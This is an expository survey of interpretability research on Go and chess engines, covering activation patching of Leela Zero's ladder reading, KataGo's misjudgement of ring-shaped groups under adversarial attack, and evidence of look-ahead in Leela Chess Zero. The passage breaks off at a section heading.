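In *Explaining AlphaGo*, Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019) studied which stones a new move works with, using ELF OpenGo's 20-block value network on the 19×19 board. They trained copies of the network to approximate its output from only part of the board, either 13×13 or 10×10 points. The new stone probably matters in the region whose copy responds to it most. They then ran the networks with and without the new stone, found the activations that changed, and traced the contributions to those activations back to individual stones.

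To test the result, they asked 4-dan players to rate how strongly each stone was related to the new move. The method's ratings had a similarity of 0.3633 to the players', on a scale from 0 to 1. If the measure follows its usual formula, the two sets of ratings shared about 53% of their total weight. The players rated the explanations 3.7 out of 5 on average, between "acceptable" and "good".

These numbers are hard to judge without a comparison. A simple rule that rates stones by their distance from the new move might also agree with the players fairly well. Two of the three networks behind each explanation are imitations, so part of the explanation may describe the imitations instead of ELF OpenGo.

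Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, use a more exact definition. They measure White's advantage v as the logarithm of the odds that White wins. An interaction is the part of v that appears only when a whole set of stones is present. To calculate it, they remove the stones in every possible combination and evaluate each board:

```
I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T),  over every subset T of S
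```

Here v(T) is White's advantage when only the stones in T remain from the set under study, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of stones. For two white stones, A and B, with invented values:

| Stones left on the board | White's chance of winning | v |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 52.5% | 0.1 |
| only A | 57.4% | 0.3 |
| only B | 55.0% | 0.2 |
| both | 76.9% | 1.2 |

A alone adds 0.2 and B alone adds 0.1. Together they add 1.1, so the interaction is 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. Most of the benefit comes from having both, as might happen if the two stones together completed an eye.

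Sometimes either stone alone has the full effect, for instance if each would break the same ladder. If each stone adds 0.8 alone and the two together also add 0.8, the formula gives 0.8 for each stone and −0.8 for the pair. Zhou and colleagues add OR interactions, which describe this case with a single effect of 0.8 that applies when at least one of the stones is present.

They applied the method to KataGo's value network. The number of boards doubles with each stone analyzed, so they chose five white and five black stones per position, which gives 1,024 boards, and left the rest of the position unchanged. Between 80% and 85% of the interactions had negligible effects. Many of the others involved a lot of stones, partly because KataGo's evaluation levels off when one side has far more stones than the other. After they corrected for this, more than 90% of the interactions across 50 positions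 were small, but a single position still needed about 100 to 250 interactions.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the interactions closely reproduced KataGo's output on all 1,024 boards. This is weak evidence, because a complete set of interactions can reproduce any function of ten stones. The finding that few interactions are large is more informative, but it depends partly on the method, which divides the output between AND and OR effects to minimize their total size. Applying the method to an untrained network would show how much of the result is due to KataGo.

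The researchers then marked 50 combinations of stones with guidance from professional players and calculated how much each contributed. Some results matched the players' judgement, such as a white stone that lowered the value of a combination because it wasted a move. Others puzzled them. In one game, a combination of three stones was worth +1.00 to White, which multiplies White's odds of winning by about 2.7. Another combination that shared two of those stones was worth −1.15.

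The puzzling values could reflect knowledge that people lack, as Zhou and colleagues hope. They could also come from removing stones, because many of the resulting boards would never occur in a game and KataGo may evaluate them unreliably.

These interactions require only inputs and outputs, so unlike Ling and colleagues' method or a probe, they don't show which layer or channel is responsible.

### Explaining moves without reading the network

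Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, also leave the network closed. Their method, BinProp, uses a language model to find motifs, which are short Python functions that return true or false for a board. The Go version works as follows:

1. KataGo supplies 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing 19×19 positions from games between strong players.
2. The language model proposes a motif. BinProp keeps it if it is true more often in the winning positions, by more than one percentage point, and does not overlap too much with a better motif.
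3. After 100 proposals, BinProp explains a particular move by choosing motifs that tend to be true in good continuations of that move and false in continuations of a weaker one.

Press and Golubev test each motif on 24 new positions, split into three groups of eight. In the first group, the good move was played and its advantage remains. In the second, the weaker move was played. In the third, the good move was played but a later mistake lost the advantage, so these positions look much like the first group. The motif's score is its lowest accuracy on the three groups. This catches motifs that fit the examples by accident, such as one that required three black stones on a fixed part of the board.

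BinProp improved the Go score of all eight language models tested by 0.055 to 0.158, compared with asking the same model for motifs directly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved the highest score with BinProp, 0.314, up from 0.159.

The scores are still low. A function that answered at random for each position would average about 0.35, because it would usually get some positions right in all three groups. Real motifs often score near zero because they give the same answer on similar boards. BinProp's motifs clearly score better than the directly prompted ones, but on average they are far from separating good positions from bad.

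In chess, Press and Golubev also compared BinProp with a commentary method based on 21 concept probes for the Leela Chess Zero network. With Fable 5 as the language model in both, BinProp scored 0.296 and the probe-based method scored 0.051. A language model first had to turn the commentary into code, and commentary that failed this step scored zero, so the comparison is not a fair test of probing itself.

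Press and Golubev state that their score does not measure whether a motif matches the engine's internal reasoning. For example, one motif from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol compares how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties. It may help explain why a move is good even if KataGo computes nothing similar. But every motif is a program that gives an exact answer for any board, so a researcher could use it to label positions and train a probe for it, even if Go players have never named the concept.

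## Tracing how a network judges a ladder

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Haoxing Du traced most of a ladder breaker's effect on Leela Zero's 40-block, 19×19 network to channel 118 in the first five blocks. Du measured how much of the effect each part of the network carries by copying activations between matched boards.

### Fifty pairs of boards

Each of the 50 pairs shows an unfinished ladder once with a breaker and once without. Black is always the attacker and moves next. The ladder's position and length and the breaker's position vary between pairs. Du used only two starting lengths, because the network judged shorter and longer ladders much less accurately. Players rarely play a ladder out, so Du thinks long ones were scarce in the training games.

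Du measured the effect of a breaker using the natural logarithm of the ladder move's probability. This logarithm averages −0.925 without a breaker (a probability of 39.7%) and −3.375 with one (3.4%). The effect to be explained is the difference of 2.45.

### Activation patching and the recovery score

Activation patching tests whether a chosen set of activations carries this effect:

1. Run the network on the board with the breaker and save its activations.
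2. Run it on the board without the breaker, but overwrite the chosen activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record the log probability of the ladder move.

If the chosen activations have nothing to do with the breaker, the result stays at −0.925. If they carry the whole effect, it falls to −3.375. The recovery score places the result between these two:

```
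score = (patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker)
```

A patched value of −2.883 gives (−2.883 + 0.925) / (−3.375 + 0.925) = 0.799, or 79.9% of the effect.

An older method, ablation, sets activations to zero, which removes all the information they carry, including information about the rest of the board. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that patching is more selective because it changes only what differs between the two inputs.

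### Path patching

A patch in an early block affects every later block, so its score doesn't show which route the information took. Path patching changes only what one part of the network receives from another.

It works most naturally when each block adds a contribution to a running total. Leela Zero's blocks apply a ReLU after the addition, so Du rewrote each block's contribution as ReLU(x + F(x)) − x, where x is the block's input and F(x) is its usual correction. Adding this contribution to x gives exactly the block's original output.

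Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the method with a network of two such layers. With invented numbers, suppose the first layer doubles its input and the second triples its own:

```
output = x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)),   where f(x) = 2x and g(y) = 3y
```

Let x be 1 on the working board and 2 on the broken one. The first layer then outputs 2 on the working board and 4 on the broken one. Copying the 4 into the working run has these effects:

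| Where the copied 4 goes | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 + 2 + 9 = 12 | 0 |
| Only to the final sum | 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 | +2 |
| Only to the second layer | 1 + 2 + 15 = 18 | +6 |
| To both, as in ordinary patching | 1 + 4 + 15 = 20 | +8 |

Three quarters of the first layer's effect passes through the second. In a real network, the parts of an effect may not add up exactly, because ReLU makes them interact. A network with forty blocks also has 2⁴⁰ routes, about a trillion, which is far too many to test one by one.

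### One channel in the first five blocks

Du began by patching each of the 256 channels in turn. Thirteen had an effect below 0.1% and another 91 between 0.1% and 1%, so a large part of the network seemed to play no role in judging the breaker.

Path patching then showed that blocks before number 10 (counting from 0) had almost no direct effect on the ladder move, and that the direct effect grew towards the end of the network. A few late blocks had an effect in the opposite direction. Du suggests they keep the network from becoming overconfident, but nobody has confirmed this.

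When Du included the effects that blocks have through later blocks, the first five blocks now stood out, which suggests that they compute something the rest of the network depends on. Most of their effect was in channel 118. Patching that channel alone in layers 0–4 gave a recovery score of 79.9%, compared with 15.7% for the next best channel, 244.

| Patch | Recovery score | Log probability | Probability of the ladder move |
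|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −0.925 | 39.7% |
| Channel 244, layers 0–4 | 15.7% | −1.310 | 27.0% |
| Channel 118, layers 0–4 | 79.9% | −2.883 | 5.6% |
| Everything | 100% | −3.375 | 3.4% |

The patch to channel 118 replaces five 19×19 grids, or 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million numbers that the 40 blocks output. Replacing these numbers, about one in 2,000, is enough to make the network treat a working ladder almost as if it were broken.

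The size of the contrast between the two channels depends on the scale. Measured in plain probability, channel 118 accounts for 94% of the fall and channel 244 for 35%. Channel 118 comes first on either scale, but channel 244 looks much less negligible in plain probability. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that choices of scale like this can lead to quite different conclusions about which parts of a network matter.

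The signal also appears about as early as it can. On Du's example board, the breaker cannot affect the activations at the ladder move until the fourth block, and by the fifth, channel 118 looks drastically different on the two boards. A stricter test would move the breaker further away and check whether the signal appears correspondingly later.

### What remained unexplained

Du could not explain how the network computes channel 118. Du repeated path patching backwards from the channel and found 154 layer-channel pairs that contribute to its signal: 41 in layer 0, 58 in layer 1, 37 in layer 2 and 18 in layer 3. Together they recover only 31.5% of the ladder effect, or about two fifths of what channel 118 carries. The rest must come from many smaller contributions or from interactions that the search missed.

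The later part of the route is also unknown. Du decided against mapping it because the network has 10,240 combinations of layer and channel. The largest such map at the time was of the language model GPT-2 small, which has 156 components.

Channel 118 doesn't detect ladders. When Du removed the ladder by moving one Black stone, the policy changed completely, but the channel's output looked nearly the same. Other channels must therefore detect the ladder, and some later layer must combine their output with channel 118's.

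Channel 118 may mark points diagonally in line with a White stone, whatever else is on the board. The patch copies the whole grid, including the area around the breaker, where the boards' activations can differ from the first layer on. A diagonal marker would fit both the early timing and the response on boards without a ladder, but Du did not test for it.

The channel also covers only ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked on this part of the project, found that the other three directions each appear to have a similar early indicator. The network plays about equally well in all four directions, so it has apparently learned the same skill separately for each one.

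### How strong the evidence is

Both boards in a matched pair have the same ladder and the same player to move, so neither feature can cause the difference in the output. Patching also cannot find the channels that recognise the ladder, because they hold the same values on both boards. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same limit in language models. Comparing a sentence about Angela Merkel with one about Joe Biden can show where a model distinguishes the two politicians, but not where it represents that the answer should be a country.

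If the board where the ladder works simply lacks the breaker, comparing the pairs cannot show whether the network detects a broken ladder or only a White stone in that area. Adding a harmless stone to the working board, as described earlier, would be a better control.

General damage to the network could also raise the score. If a patch made all 362 moves equally likely, the ladder move's log probability would fall to −5.89, giving a score of about 203%. Such damage is unlikely to explain the result for channel 118, since patching most other channels did very little, but the score alone doesn't rule it out. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to compare the logits of two specific answers. In Go, these could be the ladder move and a good move elsewhere, though researchers should also check each logit separately, because damage can affect the comparison too.

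All of Du's scores come from copying activations from the board where the ladder is broken to the one where it works. This tests whether the copied activations are sufficient to make the network reject the ladder, but not whether they are necessary. Suppose channels A and B each signal a breaker, and either signal is enough. Copying A into the working run makes the network reject the move, but copying A's value from the working run into the broken run changes nothing, because B still signals the breaker. If the network instead needs both signals, copying either one alone into the working run has no effect, so a search that patches one channel at a time misses both. Channel 118 is clearly sufficient for most of the effect, but only the reverse experiment, copying its value from the working run into the broken one, would show how much the network depends on it.

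The average could also hide large differences between boards. An average of 80% could mean that every pair scores about 80%, or that 40 pairs score 100% and ten score 0% because the network handles them differently. Du gives no range for the 79.9%.

This matters because Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that patching scores in language models vary a lot, even between inputs of the same kind. When they repeated searches for the important connections on resampled data, they often got different sets. They recommend reporting the overlap between sets, which is the number of shared items divided by the number that appear in either set. If two searches each found 154 combinations and shared 100 of them, the overlap would be 100 / 208, or 48%. Channel 118 leads by such a wide margin that resampling would probably not displace it,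 but the list of 154 combinations is more doubtful.

Changing the type of input can matter even more. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct mechanisms in language models, so it analyses each template separately. Leela Zero's four ladder directions are a similar case, and ladders that have an unusual length or several stones near the path could be another.

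Even a perfect score would only locate the information. Localisation identifies parts of a network but "does not consider what computations they perform", as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write. A full account of the algorithm would predict channel 118's values from the stones, and the change in the policy from those values. Du shows that most of the information passes through a narrow point in the network, so researchers know where to look for both relationships.

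### Smaller networks may not notice the breaker

A test by a forum user, xela, in *How LZ reads out ladders*, suggests that the finding may not apply to smaller Leela Zero networks at all. xela gave seven of them two 19×19 positions with the same ladder in the lower left. In one the ladder works, and in the other a stone in the upper right breaks it. The policy head gave the ladder move these probabilities:

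| Network | Ladder works | Ladder is broken |
|---|---|---|
| 5 blocks, earlier | 28% | 29% |
| 5 blocks, later | 54% | 57% |
| 6 blocks | 53% | 54% |
| 10 blocks | 50% | 47% |
| 15 blocks | 88% | 93% |
| 20 blocks | 78% | 82% |
| 40 blocks | 97% | 3% |

Only the largest network responded to the ladder breaker. Limited reach can't fully explain why the smaller ones didn't, because ten blocks are enough to carry information across the board. The larger networks also came later in the project, so the table doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training.

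These results come from one pair of positions, in which the stones in the other three corners also changed colour. The 40-block network might have learned only that a friendly stone in the far corner is good for the defender. Another user therefore suggested moving the breaker one point at a time until it stops working, to see whether the network's output changes at that point.

A third user found a position that a later network still misjudged. Black had just played a ladder breaker, and the network chose a reply that did not repair the ladder. In 1.3 million simulations, it tried the laddered stone's escape only three times.

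### A proposed repetition on a 9×9 board

The following proposed design would test whether self-play training tends to produce a bottleneck like channel 118. The numbers in it are suggestions.

The test would use five 9×9 networks that differ only in their random seed, each with eight blocks of 64 channels. That is twice the depth needed to reach across the board, which leaves room for the signal to appear in later blocks. The input should contain only stones, recent positions and the colour to move. KataGo's ladder inputs would spoil the test, especially a plane that, according to Wu, marks moves that catch the opponent in a ladder.

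The ladder from the earlier 7×7 example also works on this board:

```
     A B C D E F G H J
 9   . . c . . . . . .
 8   . . c . . . . b .
 7   . . c . . . b . .
 6   . . . . . b . . .
 5   . . . . . . . . .
 4   . . * . . . . . .
 3   . X O . . . . . .
 2   . . X X . . . . .
 1   . . . . . . . . .
```

Black starts the ladder at the star. A White stone on any point marked b breaks it. The points marked c are the same distances from the star (three, four and five), but a White stone there doesn't affect the ladder. Each test set has three boards, one with no extra stone, one with a breaker and one with a control stone at the same distance as the breaker. The other stones should come from self-play games so the boards resemble the training data. A short program should confirm that each ladder works or fails as intended. As before, the extra stone must appear in the history planes too.

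The experiment then has five steps:

1. Measure the gap in the ladder move's log probability between the breaker board and the control board. If there is no clear gap, there is nothing to trace.
2. On half of the test sets, copy each channel from the breaker board into the control board over the first three blocks, and pick the channel with the highest recovery score.
3. Measure that channel's score on the other half, with a range from resampling the test sets. Repeat the measurement using the difference between two moves' logits.
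4. Copy the channel in the reverse direction, to see whether the network needs it. Also copy it from the control board into the board with no extra stone, which should have little effect.
5. Analyse each ladder direction separately.

Because of their distances from the star, a breaker at F6 can influence it after the first block, but one at G7 or H8 can do so only after the second. If the network reads ladders as early as possible, patches at the star's point should start to work one block later for the two distant breakers. Any earlier effect for those two would point to a bug.

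Networks trained from different seeds should be compared by the score of each network's best channel rather than by channel number, because training could put the same signal in channel 5 of one network and channel 40 of another. A high score is slightly less surprising in these 64-channel networks than in Leela Zero, which has 256 channels, because each channel is a larger share of the network.

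Repeating the steps on about 20 checkpoints per network would show whether the bottleneck appears together with the skill. Early checkpoints may have almost no gap, which would make the recovery score meaningless. With probabilities of 54% and 53%, for example, the gap is only 0.019, so a random change of 0.01 would shift the score by about 50 percentage points. Ladder skill can also appear and disappear during training, so each checkpoint needs its own behavioural test. Tian and colleagues built their test from 100 games on an online server and added every rotation and reflection. Their test is a good example to follow because the positions come from real play.

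The strongest evidence against a general bottleneck would be a clear gap in all five final networks with no dominant channel to explain it. If the best early channel recovered less than a quarter of the gap on the held-out boards in at least four of the networks, channel 118 would look like a peculiarity of one large network. If a dominant channel did appear but had the same effect when copied from the control board, it would be marking extra stones rather than broken ladders.

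## Explaining why networks misjudge ring-shaped groups

Strong Go networks often judge a large group to be safe when the opponent can capture it, if the group's stones form a closed ring. The artificial 9×9 position below shows the shape:

```
     A B C D E F G H J
 9   . . . . . . . . .
 8   . . O O O O O . .
 7   . O X X X X X O .
 6   . O X O O O X O .
 5   . . X O . O X O .
 4   . O X O O O X O .
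 3   . O X X X X X O .
 2   . . O O O O O . .
 1   . . . . . . . . .
```

Black's 16 stones have one liberty, at B5, and White can capture them all by playing there. If the stone at G7 were white, the ring would be broken, but the other 15 black stones would still be connected, B5 would still be their only liberty, and the white stones inside would still be cut off from those outside. In real cases the ring usually has more liberties, and a network can misjudge the closed ring but judge the broken one correctly.

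### How researchers found the error

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* trained an attacker program solely to beat KataGo. It trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and used that copy's network to predict the replies. The first attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. When the researchers blocked that trick, a second attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group, which it then captured.

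The second attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million. It otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without computer help to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero.

KataGo typically estimated its winning chance at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The attacks that beat KataGo with search generally started at least three moves before the capture, so most positions in the search tree still contained the misjudged ring, and averaging their evaluations could not cancel the error.

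### Where KataGo's activations diverge

The same paper compares activations in KataGo's 40-block, 256-channel network on four pairs of 19×19 boards, without search:

| Source of the position | Difference between the boards | State of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Two adjacent stones swap colours, which breaks the ring | Dead |
| A researcher's game against KataGo | One stone changes colour, which breaks the ring | Dead |
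| Adapted from one of the attacker's games | One stone moves by one point, which leaves the ring incomplete | Alive |
| The same game, with the ring already broken | The latest move is on a different point | Control |

In the first three pairs, the change does not affect whether any group lives or which move is best. Yet many KataGo checkpoints gave very different evaluations of the two boards in each of the first two pairs.

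The researchers also compared nine checkpoints, spaced roughly evenly through training. The middle one was the network they had attacked. The last two had trained on some games that started from ring positions, a fix that KataGo's developers added after learning of the attack.

On the ring from the researcher's game, the checkpoints had similar activations up to about layer 11. The newest checkpoint then began to differ from the attacked network, most clearly from layers 21–22. When the researchers averaged each channel over the board, both repaired checkpoints separated from the others after layer 21. The older checkpoints differed much less, so ordinary training over a similar period does not explain the change.

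At layer 26 (the 25th residual block), two or three channels differed across the whole board between the attacked network and the newest one. The differences were clearest in the channels the paper labels M4 and K15. The same channels stood out when the researchers kept the attacked network fixed and broke the ring. The difference was fainter when the group was alive and absent in the control pair.

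These results link the channels to the error but don't show that the channels cause it. The researchers did not copy or change any activations, which is how activation patching tests for causation. They also note that the checkpoints begin to diverge before layer 26, so M4 and K15 may only reflect a mistake made in an earlier layer. They suggest these channels as a starting point for further study.

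The two channels may represent the network's overall judgement of who is winning, which changes when the ring breaks, rather than the ring itself. That would explain why they differ across the whole board, why their sign depends on whose turn it is, and why the effect is weaker when the group is alive either way. Researchers could test this with two boards without rings on which one stone decides whether a large group lives. If M4 and K15 change there too, they probably represent this judgement.

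### Counting the same stones twice

KataGo's developer, Wu, proposed a mechanism for the mistake. Convolutions pass information only between neighbouring points, so a network could count a group's liberties by passing running totals along its stones. Each stone adds its own liberties to the total from one neighbour and passes the result to the next. The totals stop at the ends of an open chain, but they can keep circulating in a ring, so the network counts the same liberties again.

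Suppose a group of 20 stones has two liberties, and each stone adds up the totals arriving from both directions. For a stone in the middle of the chain, or one on the ring that is neither next to a liberty nor opposite a stone that is, the counts would be:

| Steps along the stones | Open chain | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 | 2 | 6 |
| 40 | 2 | 8 |

A 40-block network has about 80 convolutions, enough for a total to travel around this ring four times. But each layer has its own weights, so the network can stop passing the total along before the last layer.

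To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. This takes more of its capacity, and training does little to encourage it because large rings whose safety is in doubt are rare. Wu estimates that they occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Networks handle small rings well, such as the stones around a single eye, because they are so common.

The two methods give the same answer in nearly every game, so even superhuman play is not enough to tell which one a network has learned. A researcher who finds a channel that tracks liberties on ordinary boards should therefore test it on ring-shaped groups before concluding that the network has a general rule.

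Wu's evidence is behavioural. Breaking the ring usually corrects KataGo's evaluation, even if the group inside remains surrounded. Wu also found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Minigo badly misjudge such groups, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to KataGo. Wu was more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right, but had no direct evidence from inside a network.

### Eyes or liberties

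In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu says the network may be counting eyes, liberties or both as it goes around the ring. If it counts a single eye twice, it gets two, which is enough to make an ordinary group permanently safe.

Wu considers an inflated eye count a more promising explanation than an inflated liberty count. In training games, groups with two or more eyes almost always live, whatever surrounds them, so an inflated eye count should make the network predict with high confidence that the ring is safe. An inflated liberty count has a less predictable effect, because a group with many liberties but no eyes still dies if every group around it is safe.

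This difference suggests two test positions, in both of which the ring is really dead:

| Position | Prediction if the network recounts eyes | Prediction if it recounts liberties |
|---|---|---|
| The ring has one eye, and all surrounding groups have two | Judged safe | Judged dead |
| The ring has no eyes and is losing a capturing race against a group that also has none | Judged dead | Judged safe |

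Each position needs a matching position with the ring broken, to show that the network can otherwise judge it correctly. The second position is hard to build because a network may treat the space inside a ring as a possible eye. A network that makes both mistakes could also judge both rings safe.

A researcher could test the two accounts more directly by training one probe for eyes and another for liberties on ordinary groups, then applying both to rings at every layer. If the network counts eyes or liberties more than once, the probe's count for that feature should exceed the true number in the closed ring but not in the matching broken ring. The overcount should also appear at a later layer in longer rings, because totals travelling in both directions need about 10 convolutions to meet in a 20-stone ring and 20 in a 40-stone one. Copying the eye or liberty information from the broken ring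 into the run on the closed ring would then test whether that information causes the wrong evaluation.

As with ladders, Leela Zero would be a better subject than KataGo, because of KataGo's liberty inputs and pooling layers.

In Go Magic's interview, Wu describes another shortcut that fails on rings. If the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to an eye, the eye is usually false, meaning it will not keep the group alive. But a ring that passes through two such eyes can live. This shape is called a two-headed dragon. A network using this shortcut would underrate such a ring, so the shortcut alone cannot explain an attack that depends on overrating one.

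### Attempts to repair the error

In December 2022, KataGo's training run began using ring positions as the starting point for about 0.08% of its self-play games. Wu chose the positions by hand and included similar groups with different numbers of liberties or eyes. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 simulations per move. But after further training against the repaired networks, the attacker started winning again.

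Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated this test on later networks and tried two other defences. The table shows how often an attacker trained or adapted for each network won with a ring:

| Network under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
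| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The table shows that a network can defeat one attacker and remain vulnerable to another version of the same attack. It does not show whether KataGo became more or less vulnerable over time, because the attackers had different amounts of training. The December 2023 figure for 65,536 simulations comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

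In the nine-round experiment, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the attacker to beat KataGo and training KataGo to defend itself. With at least 16 simulations per move, KataGo usually learned to beat each attacker it had trained against. The next attacker succeeded by changing the size or position of the ring, or the stones inside it. People find these versions about equally easy to handle, which suggests that the network learned particular cases instead of the general idea.

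The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which uses attention. The program played at professional level but still lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions are not the cause of the weakness and suggest that self-play may be, because training only against itself gives a program little incentive to explore such positions.

This is evidence against the idea that short-range filters cause the error. It is weaker evidence against the repeated-counting explanation, because a transformer could also learn to add up eyes or liberties over several layers without recording which ones it had already counted.

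Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the known problem positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". Ring size, eyes, liberties and neighbouring groups combine in too many ways to cover with examples. KataGo's update log for 2025 and 2026 has entries on stronger networks and the move to transformers, but none on rings. No one appears to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained attacker. Their higher ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, so they don't show whether the networks still misjudge rings.

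### ResTNet: mixing convolutions and attention

ResTNet places transformer blocks between residual blocks, so the network can process local shapes and connect distant points. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* first compares eleven six-block designs on 9×9 Go. The researchers trained each design with Gumbel AlphaZero on a million self-play games, which took about 200 GPU-hours. They then tested it in 2,000 games against four KataGo networks.

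| Board and design | Win rate against KataGo |
|---|---|
| 9×9, six residual blocks | 54.6% |
| 9×9, six transformer blocks | 39.9% |
| 9×9, two residual blocks then one transformer block, twice | 60.8% |
| 19×19, ten residual blocks | 53.6% |
| 19×19, seven residual and three transformer blocks | 60.9% |

The mixed networks won more games with equal thinking time, even though they run more slowly. The order of the blocks also matters, since another 9×9 network with four residual and two transformer blocks, but with a transformer block first, won only 43.9% of its games. The best of the eleven designs may owe part of its lead to a lucky training run, but a similar gain on the full board makes chance a less likely explanation.

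The 19×19 networks learned from a million human games instead of self-play. The researchers tested them on 24 of the original attacker's games against KataGo, using an added output that predicts each point's final owner on a scale from −1 to +1. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the residual network and 1.07 for ResTNet. If this average covers the stones in the rings, as its size suggests, predicting 0 everywhere would give an error of 1. ResTNet was much less confidently wrong than the residual network, but on average no better than a neutral guess.

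The researchers then had both networks play on from these 24 positions, 30 times each. The attacker beat the residual network in 70.4% of games and ResTNet in 23.9%. ResTNet did better against this attacker, but the researchers did not train a new attacker against it. KataGo's history suggests that a new attacker might do much better.

For ladders, the researchers trained a probe on each network to predict whether the defender escapes. On 166,500 test positions, the probe's accuracy was 59.2% for the residual network and 80.0% for ResTNet. Half the ladders worked and half failed, but uncertain predictions were counted as wrong, so 59.2% may understate how much the residual network encodes about ladders. The result shows that ladder information is easier to read from ResTNet, but it doesn't show that ResTNet uses this information to choose moves.

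### Testing for the error on a small board

The ring tests for ResTNet used only the full board, and it is still unknown whether a small Go network makes the same mistake. A 5×5 board is too small for a large ring with living groups around it. A 9×9 board can hold the 16-stone ring shown earlier, though test positions should give the ring more liberties and vary the stones around it.

The repeated-counting account also predicts that depth matters, which a researcher could test by training 9×9 networks of different depths and comparing their evaluations of matched closed and broken rings. Only a consistent gap between the two evaluations would indicate the ring error, because a weak network may misjudge both rings. A four-block network has nine convolutions. If it uses the first to find each stone's liberties, the other eight can carry the totals just far enough to meet on the far side of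 a 16-stone ring, with almost no recounting. An eight-block network has enough convolutions to count everything twice. If the four-block network overrated closed rings as strongly as the eight-block one, repeated counting would be an unlikely explanation.

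## Testing whether the network looks ahead without search

A policy head trained to match a search might use shortcuts, recognising the shapes that surround good moves without representing what happens next. It might also look ahead, which means representing a later move and using it to choose the current one. Playing strength doesn't show which method a network uses. AlphaGo Zero's raw network was far weaker than the same network with search, but it could have reached its level by either method.

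Suppose Black's first move works only because of a follow-up on Black's next turn. If the network looks ahead, it should need information from the activations at the follow-up's point to choose the first move, so replacing those activations should make that move less likely. A probe should also be able to predict the follow-up from the network's activations. If the network relies on shortcuts instead, replacing the activations at that point should have no more effect than replacing them at other points in the same area. A network could also use shortcuts in some positions and look ahead in others.

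### Evidence from chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) present the most developed evidence in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied, without search, Leela Chess Zero's policy network, a 15-layer transformer with about 109 million parameters. In one position, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so h4 is the square of the third move.

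Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that seemed most likely to require look-ahead. The network had to give each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50%, while a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave none of them more than 10%. Even the weaker network had to give the opponent's reply a high probability.

For each puzzle, they made a second board by changing one piece. The change had to make the strong network abandon the correct move but hardly affect the weak network, which ruled out obvious changes such as adding a pawn that attacks the destination square. They then copied activations from the run on the changed board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time.

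| Square patched at layer 10 | Average fall in log odds of the first move | Effect on a probability of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Destination of the third move | 1.88 | falls to 13% |
| Most sensitive of 61 other squares | 0.55 | falls to 37% |

The 61 squares exclude the changed square and the first move's destination because these naturally have large effects. The changed square mattered most in early layers, the third move's destination in middle layers, and the first move's destination in late layers. This order fits a network that evaluates the follow-up and then uses the result to choose its move.

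One attention head, L12H12, seems to carry some of this information. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Removing the single weight that links the third move's destination to the first move's reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow how a particular piece moves. If the third move was a knight move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the "knight heads" from reading the move's destination square, which should hide what the knight could do from there. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, this kind of intervention reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

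A probe trained to find the third move's destination, given the first move's, was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. The test used puzzles that the network solves and in which the reply is nearly forced, so the probe would probably do worse on ordinary positions.

In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent replies on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker in the remaining puzzles, where the special weight in L12H12 matters less than the other 4,095 weights combined, so part of the mechanism may be specific to sacrifices. The network could also be marking h4 as a dangerous square near the king without representing a sequence of moves. The experiment on piece heads makes a fixed mark less likely, because the network appears to use what the piece could do after reaching the square.

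### Longer lines and alternative moves

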